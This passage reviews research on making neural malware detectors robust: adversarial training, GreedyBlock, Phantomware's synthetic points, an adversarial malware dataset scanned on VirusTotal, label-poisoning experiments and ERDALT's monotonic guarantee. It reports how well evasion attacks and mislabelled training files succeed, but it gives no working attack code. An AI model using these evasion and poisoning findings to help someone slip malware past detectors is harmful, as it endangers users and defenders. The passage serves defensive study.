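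They then attacked each retrained network directly, using 100 malicious programs from outside the training set. This is a harder test than replaying files made against the original network. They set every detection threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The table shows each attack's success rate and the share of unaltered test malware that the network detected. The rows for moved code and replaced instructions are averages over four networks, trained with weaker or stronger versions of the attack.

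| Altered files used in training | Success of moved code | Success of replaced instructions | Success of added bytes | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Moved code | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| Replaced instructions | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95% |
| Added bytes | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |
| Influential bytes overwritten | 67% | 22% | 54% | 86% |

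Training on one attack always helped most against that attack. Training on replaced instructions gave almost no protection against added bytes and little against moved code. Training on moved code gave some protection against added bytes, possibly because both attacks insert a run of bytes chosen to mislead the network. The network trained on all three attacks came close to the best result in every column, but it detected 5 percentage points less unaltered malware than the original network.

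With 100 test files, a success rate of 14% has a 95% interval of about 8% to 22%, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The rates may also include some files that a retrained network would have missed even if they were unaltered, because the researchers chose the 100 programs based on the original network's confidence in them.

Training on randomly altered files helped much less than training on files altered, using the gradient, to exploit the network's weaknesses. Training on randomly moved code reduced the success rate of the moved-code attack from 90% to 78%, while training on gradient-guided moves reduced it to 13%. For the added-bytes attack, training on random bytes reduced the success rate from 84% to 79%, while training on gradient-guided bytes reduced it to 30%.

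But training on stronger attacks could also ruin the detector. When the training files included additions of up to 5% of a file's size instead of 1%, detection of unaltered malware fell from 96% to 17%, because keeping false alarms at 0.1% required a threshold so strict that most malware scored below it. All three attacks then succeeded about 94% of the time.

Lucas and colleagues also tested changes that they had not used in training. They adapted MAB-Malware, a tool from Song and colleagues that can rename sections, add new ones and append content. The original network detected an average of 23% of the altered files, and the network trained on all three attacks detected 49%. Training therefore helped against a new method, but much less than against the attacks used in training, which the same network detected 79% to 87% of the time. Some of MAB-Malware's changes occasionally break a program,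 so some of the missed files may not have worked.

The researchers repeated the code-moving and instruction-replacing experiments on AvastNet, a byte-reading network with a shorter input, and found the same general pattern. All the attacked files were unpacked 32-bit programs that a standard analysis tool could disassemble, so the results provide little evidence about altering packed malware. In the training set, 63% of the malicious files and 28% of the harmless ones met these and the other conditions for attack.

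### The cost, and a cheaper method

The most expensive attack originally took an average of 4,424 seconds per file. One pass through the training set needed 55,000 batches with four altered files each, or

$$4{,}424 \times 4 \times 55{,}000 \approx 9.7 \times 10^8 \text{ seconds},$$

which is about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues made the code faster, stopped each training attack after a few rounds, and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes, which reduced the time to between one and ten days. Stopping early cost little protection. Training with a single round of moved code reduced that attack's success from 90% to 30%, and ten rounds reduced it to 9%, even though the test attacks had up to 200 rounds.

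The total computation was still large. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the best all-round network from the earlier study would take about 174 days of processor time to train. Attacking a trained network to measure its robustness took another 17 days on average.

Their alternative builds on the method in the last row of the table, which finds the bytes that most influence the verdict and overwrites them with misleading values. The altered file usually doesn't work as a program, but a training file doesn't have to run, so they can skip the slow analysis needed to preserve a program's behaviour. The 2023 version weakened ordinary detection too much and gave too little protection. The 2024 version, GreedyBlock, imitates the real attacks more closely and discourages the network from giving a few bytes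 too much weight.

GreedyBlock used 91% less computing on average than the earlier adversarial training, and produced networks that were 54% more robust and 7% more accurate on ordinary files. In its best results, the strongest attack succeeded less than 20% of the time, and the networks still detected more than 95% of unaltered malware at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. GreedyBlock does not train on files from any of the three attacks used to test it, so these results are encouraging evidence that it protects against more than the files it trains on. But its designers knew those attacks and built the method to imitate them, so it is unclear how well it would resist a very different attack.

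The study also introduced quick measurements that predict how robust a network will be, such as how smoothly its score changes. The predictions had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the results of full attacks, and could cut the computing needed to find the most robust network by 50% to 80%. Such a predictor is trained on the success rates of particular attacks, so the high correlation does not show that it can predict resistance to a new attack.

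### Phantomware's synthetic malware

Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, published in October, tries to avoid dependence on particular attacks by making no altered files at all. The method is meant for the first days of a malware campaign, when a defender may have only a few examples. It works on the 128 numbers that MalConv computes just before its verdict. It starts from the numbers $g$ for a harmless program and moves them towards those of the new malware family:

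$$\tilde{m} = g + \alpha\Delta, \qquad 0.1 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The vector $\Delta$ points from harmless programs towards the family and gives more weight to the numbers that best separate the two. Each synthetic point $\tilde{m}$ is labelled malicious, although no real file corresponds to it. The method then retrains only the network's last layer on 50 of these points and a selection of real programs.

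Rullo used malware from BODMAS and about 43,000 harmless Windows files. For each of 57 malware families, he trained MalConv on the other families and only five files from that family, then tested it on the family's ten newest files. These networks detected 510 of the 570 test files, including every file from 34 families. In the other 23 families, they detected 170 of 230 files, or 74%. After he retrained with synthetic points for each of those 23 families, the networks detected 218 of the 230 files, or 95%.

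The retrained networks also raised more false alarms, flagging between 1% and 8% of harmless files, while the original networks flagged fewer than 1%. Lowering the original networks' threshold would also have caught more malware. *Phantomware* does not compare the networks at equal false-alarm rates, which would show how much the synthetic points added.

Rullo also retrained the networks on real altered files made with 11 attacks. These networks performed about as well as those trained on synthetic points, except on five families, where they did worse. Together the attacks produced 4,336 evasive files from 285 originals, or about 15 per original, with some for every family. Rullo argues that the attacks are unreliable because they may yield few useful files, but the average he gives for all of them combined, about 1.4 evasive files per original, is the average for a single attack. Their clearer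 disadvantage was time, since running all 11 on one family took about 11 hours, compared with six minutes for the synthetic points.

His results do support the claim that variety can matter more than quantity. For one family, the original network detected only one of the ten test files. Retraining on five files from one attack raised that to ten, while retraining on 49 files from another raised it only to four. Ten test files are too few to rank the attacks, though, and the ranking changed from one family to another.

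In a separate transfer test, Rullo ran 1,961 altered files that had fooled the original MalConv on the Phantomware versions, which detected 1,886 of them, or 96%. If these versions also detected all the files before they were altered, the transfer rate was 3.8%. That is low for models that differ only in their last layer, which would normally be expected to share many weaknesses.

The test is easier than it looks. Its altered files apparently came from the same few malicious programs per family that the networks had seen in training, and the higher false-alarm rate made detection easier. The attacks also kept altering a program after it first fooled the original network, so one program could produce several evasive files, and the 1,961 files are not independent tests. Rullo did not attack the retrained networks directly, whereas Lucas and colleagues did attack theirs. The 96% result shows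 that the retrained networks recognise evasive files made against the original network, but it does not measure how well they would resist new attacks aimed at them.

### Testing on the attacks used for training

In 2025, Matouš Kozák and colleagues published EXE-scanner, a second detector trained only on adversarial malware. It checks files that an existing detector has passed as harmless. According to Rullo, it raised detection of adversarial files from 91% to more than 97%. But Rullo criticises it because its training and test files came from the same attacks, and says it may have learned the marks left by the attack tools instead of anything common to evasive malware.

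The criticism of EXE-scanner is reasonable, but Rullo extends it to the 2023 study by Lucas and colleagues, where it does not apply because they tested each network on attacks it had not trained on and used MAB-Malware as a further check. Rullo also cites a 2026 study by Mashal Zainab and colleagues that tested this question directly. By his account, they found that adversarial training helped in some cases but did not consistently protect against different attacks, and that transfer varied considerably between models and datasets.

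### 44,347 altered files on VirusTotal

A defender who wants more variety can combine several attack tools. In May 2026, David Košťál and Martin Jureček published a collection for this purpose in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. It has 44,347 altered files from 17 malware families and 33,596 sorted by type, such as trojans or spyware. The high evasion rates against EMBER's 2018 trees mentioned earlier come from this dataset.

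The 98.35% rate for the family collection counts only originals that the trees had detected. The trees missed 92.5% of all altered files in the collection, but they had already missed more than half of the originals. In 3,001 cases, the trees missed the original but detected the altered version. Pesidious, a tool that had targeted a different model, produced all but one of these.

Košťál and Jureček also scanned some of their files on VirusTotal. None of the tools had targeted a commercial product, so a fall in detections there is evidence of transfer. Most of ten leading products resisted the altered files well, but some of the other products missed many files from most of the tools. Files made against the EMBER trees were generally less successful than files made against other models. The paper charts the results for each tool and product but gives no overall detection rate or transfer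 rate.

The poor results of the tools aimed at EMBER do not prove that EMBER is a bad source model. GAMMA, which used MalConv as its source here and did well on VirusTotal, also added the most content, increasing file size by more than 1,000% on average in the collection sorted by type. The amount of change may matter more than which changes are made, as the earlier transfer studies suggested. Košťál and Jureček also cite results for AMG that fit this explanation. When AMG had learned which changes fooled the EMBER trees, its files evaded commercial products only 2.3% of the time on average, compared with 11.7% when it chose changes at random.

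### When altered files get the wrong label

Adversarial training requires correct labels, but evasive files are the ones an automatic labelling system is most likely to mislabel. Košťál and Jureček tested the consequences by training new sets of trees on EMBER-style features, with altered files making up between 0.1% and 20% of the training data. They labelled a proportion τ of the altered files "harmless" and the rest correctly. They used τ to represent a transfer rate, the proportion of evasive files that would also evade a second detector if it supplied the labels.

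Before altered files were added to the training data, 26.1% of the altered test files in the family collection evaded the new trees. When mislabelled altered files made up 0.5% of the training data, evasion rose to 92.8%. The F1 score, measured only on unaltered programs, was 0.996 in both cases, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen no sign of a problem.

Correct labels had the opposite effect. With τ at 0 or 0.1, evasion usually fell below 26.1%, but with τ at 0.2 or more it rose at every tested share of altered files. The collection sorted by type tolerated slightly more mislabelling. Its evasion rate started at 72.9%, which left less room for an increase.

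Files from the same tool often share traces, such as added content, that are rare in other programs. If nearly every training file with a certain trace is labelled "harmless", the trees can learn to associate the trace with harmless files, possibly from only a few examples. Correct labels may help for the same reason, because the trees can learn to associate the trace with malware. The test files came from the same tools and families as the added training files, so this experiment cannot show whether correctly labelled examples protect against a new tool.

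The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% may also be larger than it would be in a more varied corpus. The family collection has only 17 families, and trees trained on it detected 27.5% of malware in the other collection. The researchers ran the experiment before they discovered that Pesidious had sometimes produced identical files from different originals, but they believe these duplicates had little effect.

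### What this means for antivirus votes

The large public corpora take their labels from many antivirus products instead of one detector. Under EMBER's rule, a file is labeled harmless only if no product flags it and malicious only if more than 40 do. An altered file therefore has to fool every product to be labeled harmless. This makes τ closer to the share of files that evade all the products, which should be much lower than the transfer rate to any one of them.

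A strict labelling rule can also keep altered malware out of the training data. In the 2020 VirusTotal test, the files altered with selected harmless content still averaged 34.5 detections. Many would have counted as neither harmless nor malicious under EMBER's rule, so a detector trained on such a corpus would learn nothing from them. Lucas and colleagues used programs labelled in a similar way, with either no detections or at least 40, so their adversarial training restored a kind of file that the labelling had probably removed. EMBER2024 requires only five unrelated detections, which would keep more altered malware in the corpus with the correct label.

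The remaining risk comes from malware that every product misses. EMBER2024's challenge set includes 4,868 Windows programs that no product flagged at first. Labels based on first scans would have marked them all as harmless. They would make up about 0.2% of a training set the size of EMBER2024's 2.34 million Windows files, a share within the range that Košťál and Jureček tested. The damage may not be similar, though, because the challenge files have many different origins and may have no common trace to learn. Rescanning after at least 30 days corrected these labels, but it cannot correct the labels of malware that every product still misses.

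More data does not remove this risk, because the experiments varied the share of altered files in the training set. A share of 0.5% is 3,000 of EMBER's 600,000 labelled files and 62,500 of FireEye's 12.5 million. Mislabelling 0.5% of the files would be harder in a larger corpus, but if automatic labelling fails at a constant rate, the share stays the same as the corpus grows.

### ERDALT and its guarantee

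*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) instead restricts the form of the detector. If an attacker's changes can only increase a file's features, and the detector's score never falls when a feature rises, then no combination of those changes, however large, can make a detected file look harmless. Smoothing defences guarantee protection only against sufficiently small changes.

Many EMBER features do not behave this way. Adding bytes of one value raises that value's frequency but lowers the frequencies of all the others. The study's framework, ERDALT, therefore learns combinations of features that the known attacks cannot lower. For example, if an attacker replaces one function call with an equivalent one, the first call's count falls and the second's rises, but their sum does not change.

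ERDALT learns these combinations from pairs of original and altered files. For each change *T* to a program *P*, it records the effect on the features,

$$\delta = \phi(T(P)) - \phi(P),$$

and trains a linear layer *L* so that no entry of $L(\delta)$ is negative. The rest of the network can only raise the score when an output of *L* rises. After a series of changes with effects $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, the altered program *P′* satisfies

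$$L(\phi(P')) = L(\phi(P)) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\delta_i) \ge L(\phi(P)),$$

so its score is at least as high as the original's.

This proof requires that the set of possible effects is finite and that training includes all of them. A new kind of change or a familiar change with a new effect can break the guarantee. For instance, adding the same 10 KB shifts the byte frequencies of a small program more than those of a large one. ERDALT also enforces the condition on *L* through a penalty during training, so the guarantee holds only if training satisfies it. The researchers therefore call ERDALT empirically robust and reserve "certifiably robust" for detectors whose features an attacker provably cannot lower.

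Each defence received 1,033 adversarial examples and was tested with eight attacks on 200 malicious programs it had detected. The table gives the AUC on ordinary files and the share of the 200 programs for which every attack failed. All detectors used EMBER features.

| Detector and defence | AUC | Programs for which every attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no defence | 0.916 | 82% |
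| Boosted trees, no defence | 0.975 | 75% |
| Boosted trees, adversarial training | 0.976 | About 95% |
| Boosted trees, only features that the attacks never lowered | 0.938 | 100% |
| ERDALT | 0.930 | 96% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 0.855 | 100% |

ERDALT was about as robust as the adversarially trained trees but less accurate. Its chance of scoring a malicious file below a harmless one was 7.0%, compared with 2.4% for the trees. Part of that gap comes from the type of model, since the unprotected neural network was also less accurate than the trees. ERDALT was more accurate and more robust than that network. Restricting the network without the linear layer reduced both accuracy and robustness (to a 12.6% chance of misranking the two files and 71.5% robustness), which suggests that the layer's learned combinations are essential.

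The training and test attacks came from the same software library, and the study reports no test on an attack method left out of training. Its high scores are therefore open to the objection Rullo raised against EXE-scanner. The test malware did come from 550 families absent from training, so the results cover new malware but not new kinds of alteration.

*How to Train your Antivirus* retrained the machine-learning part of a commercial product that runs programs and classifies reports of their behaviour. Its method, AutoRobust, searches for changes that hide malware and trains on them. It reached near-perfect robustness without reducing accuracy on ordinary files, but its probabilistic guarantee likewise applies only to attackers limited to changes the defender has defined in advance.
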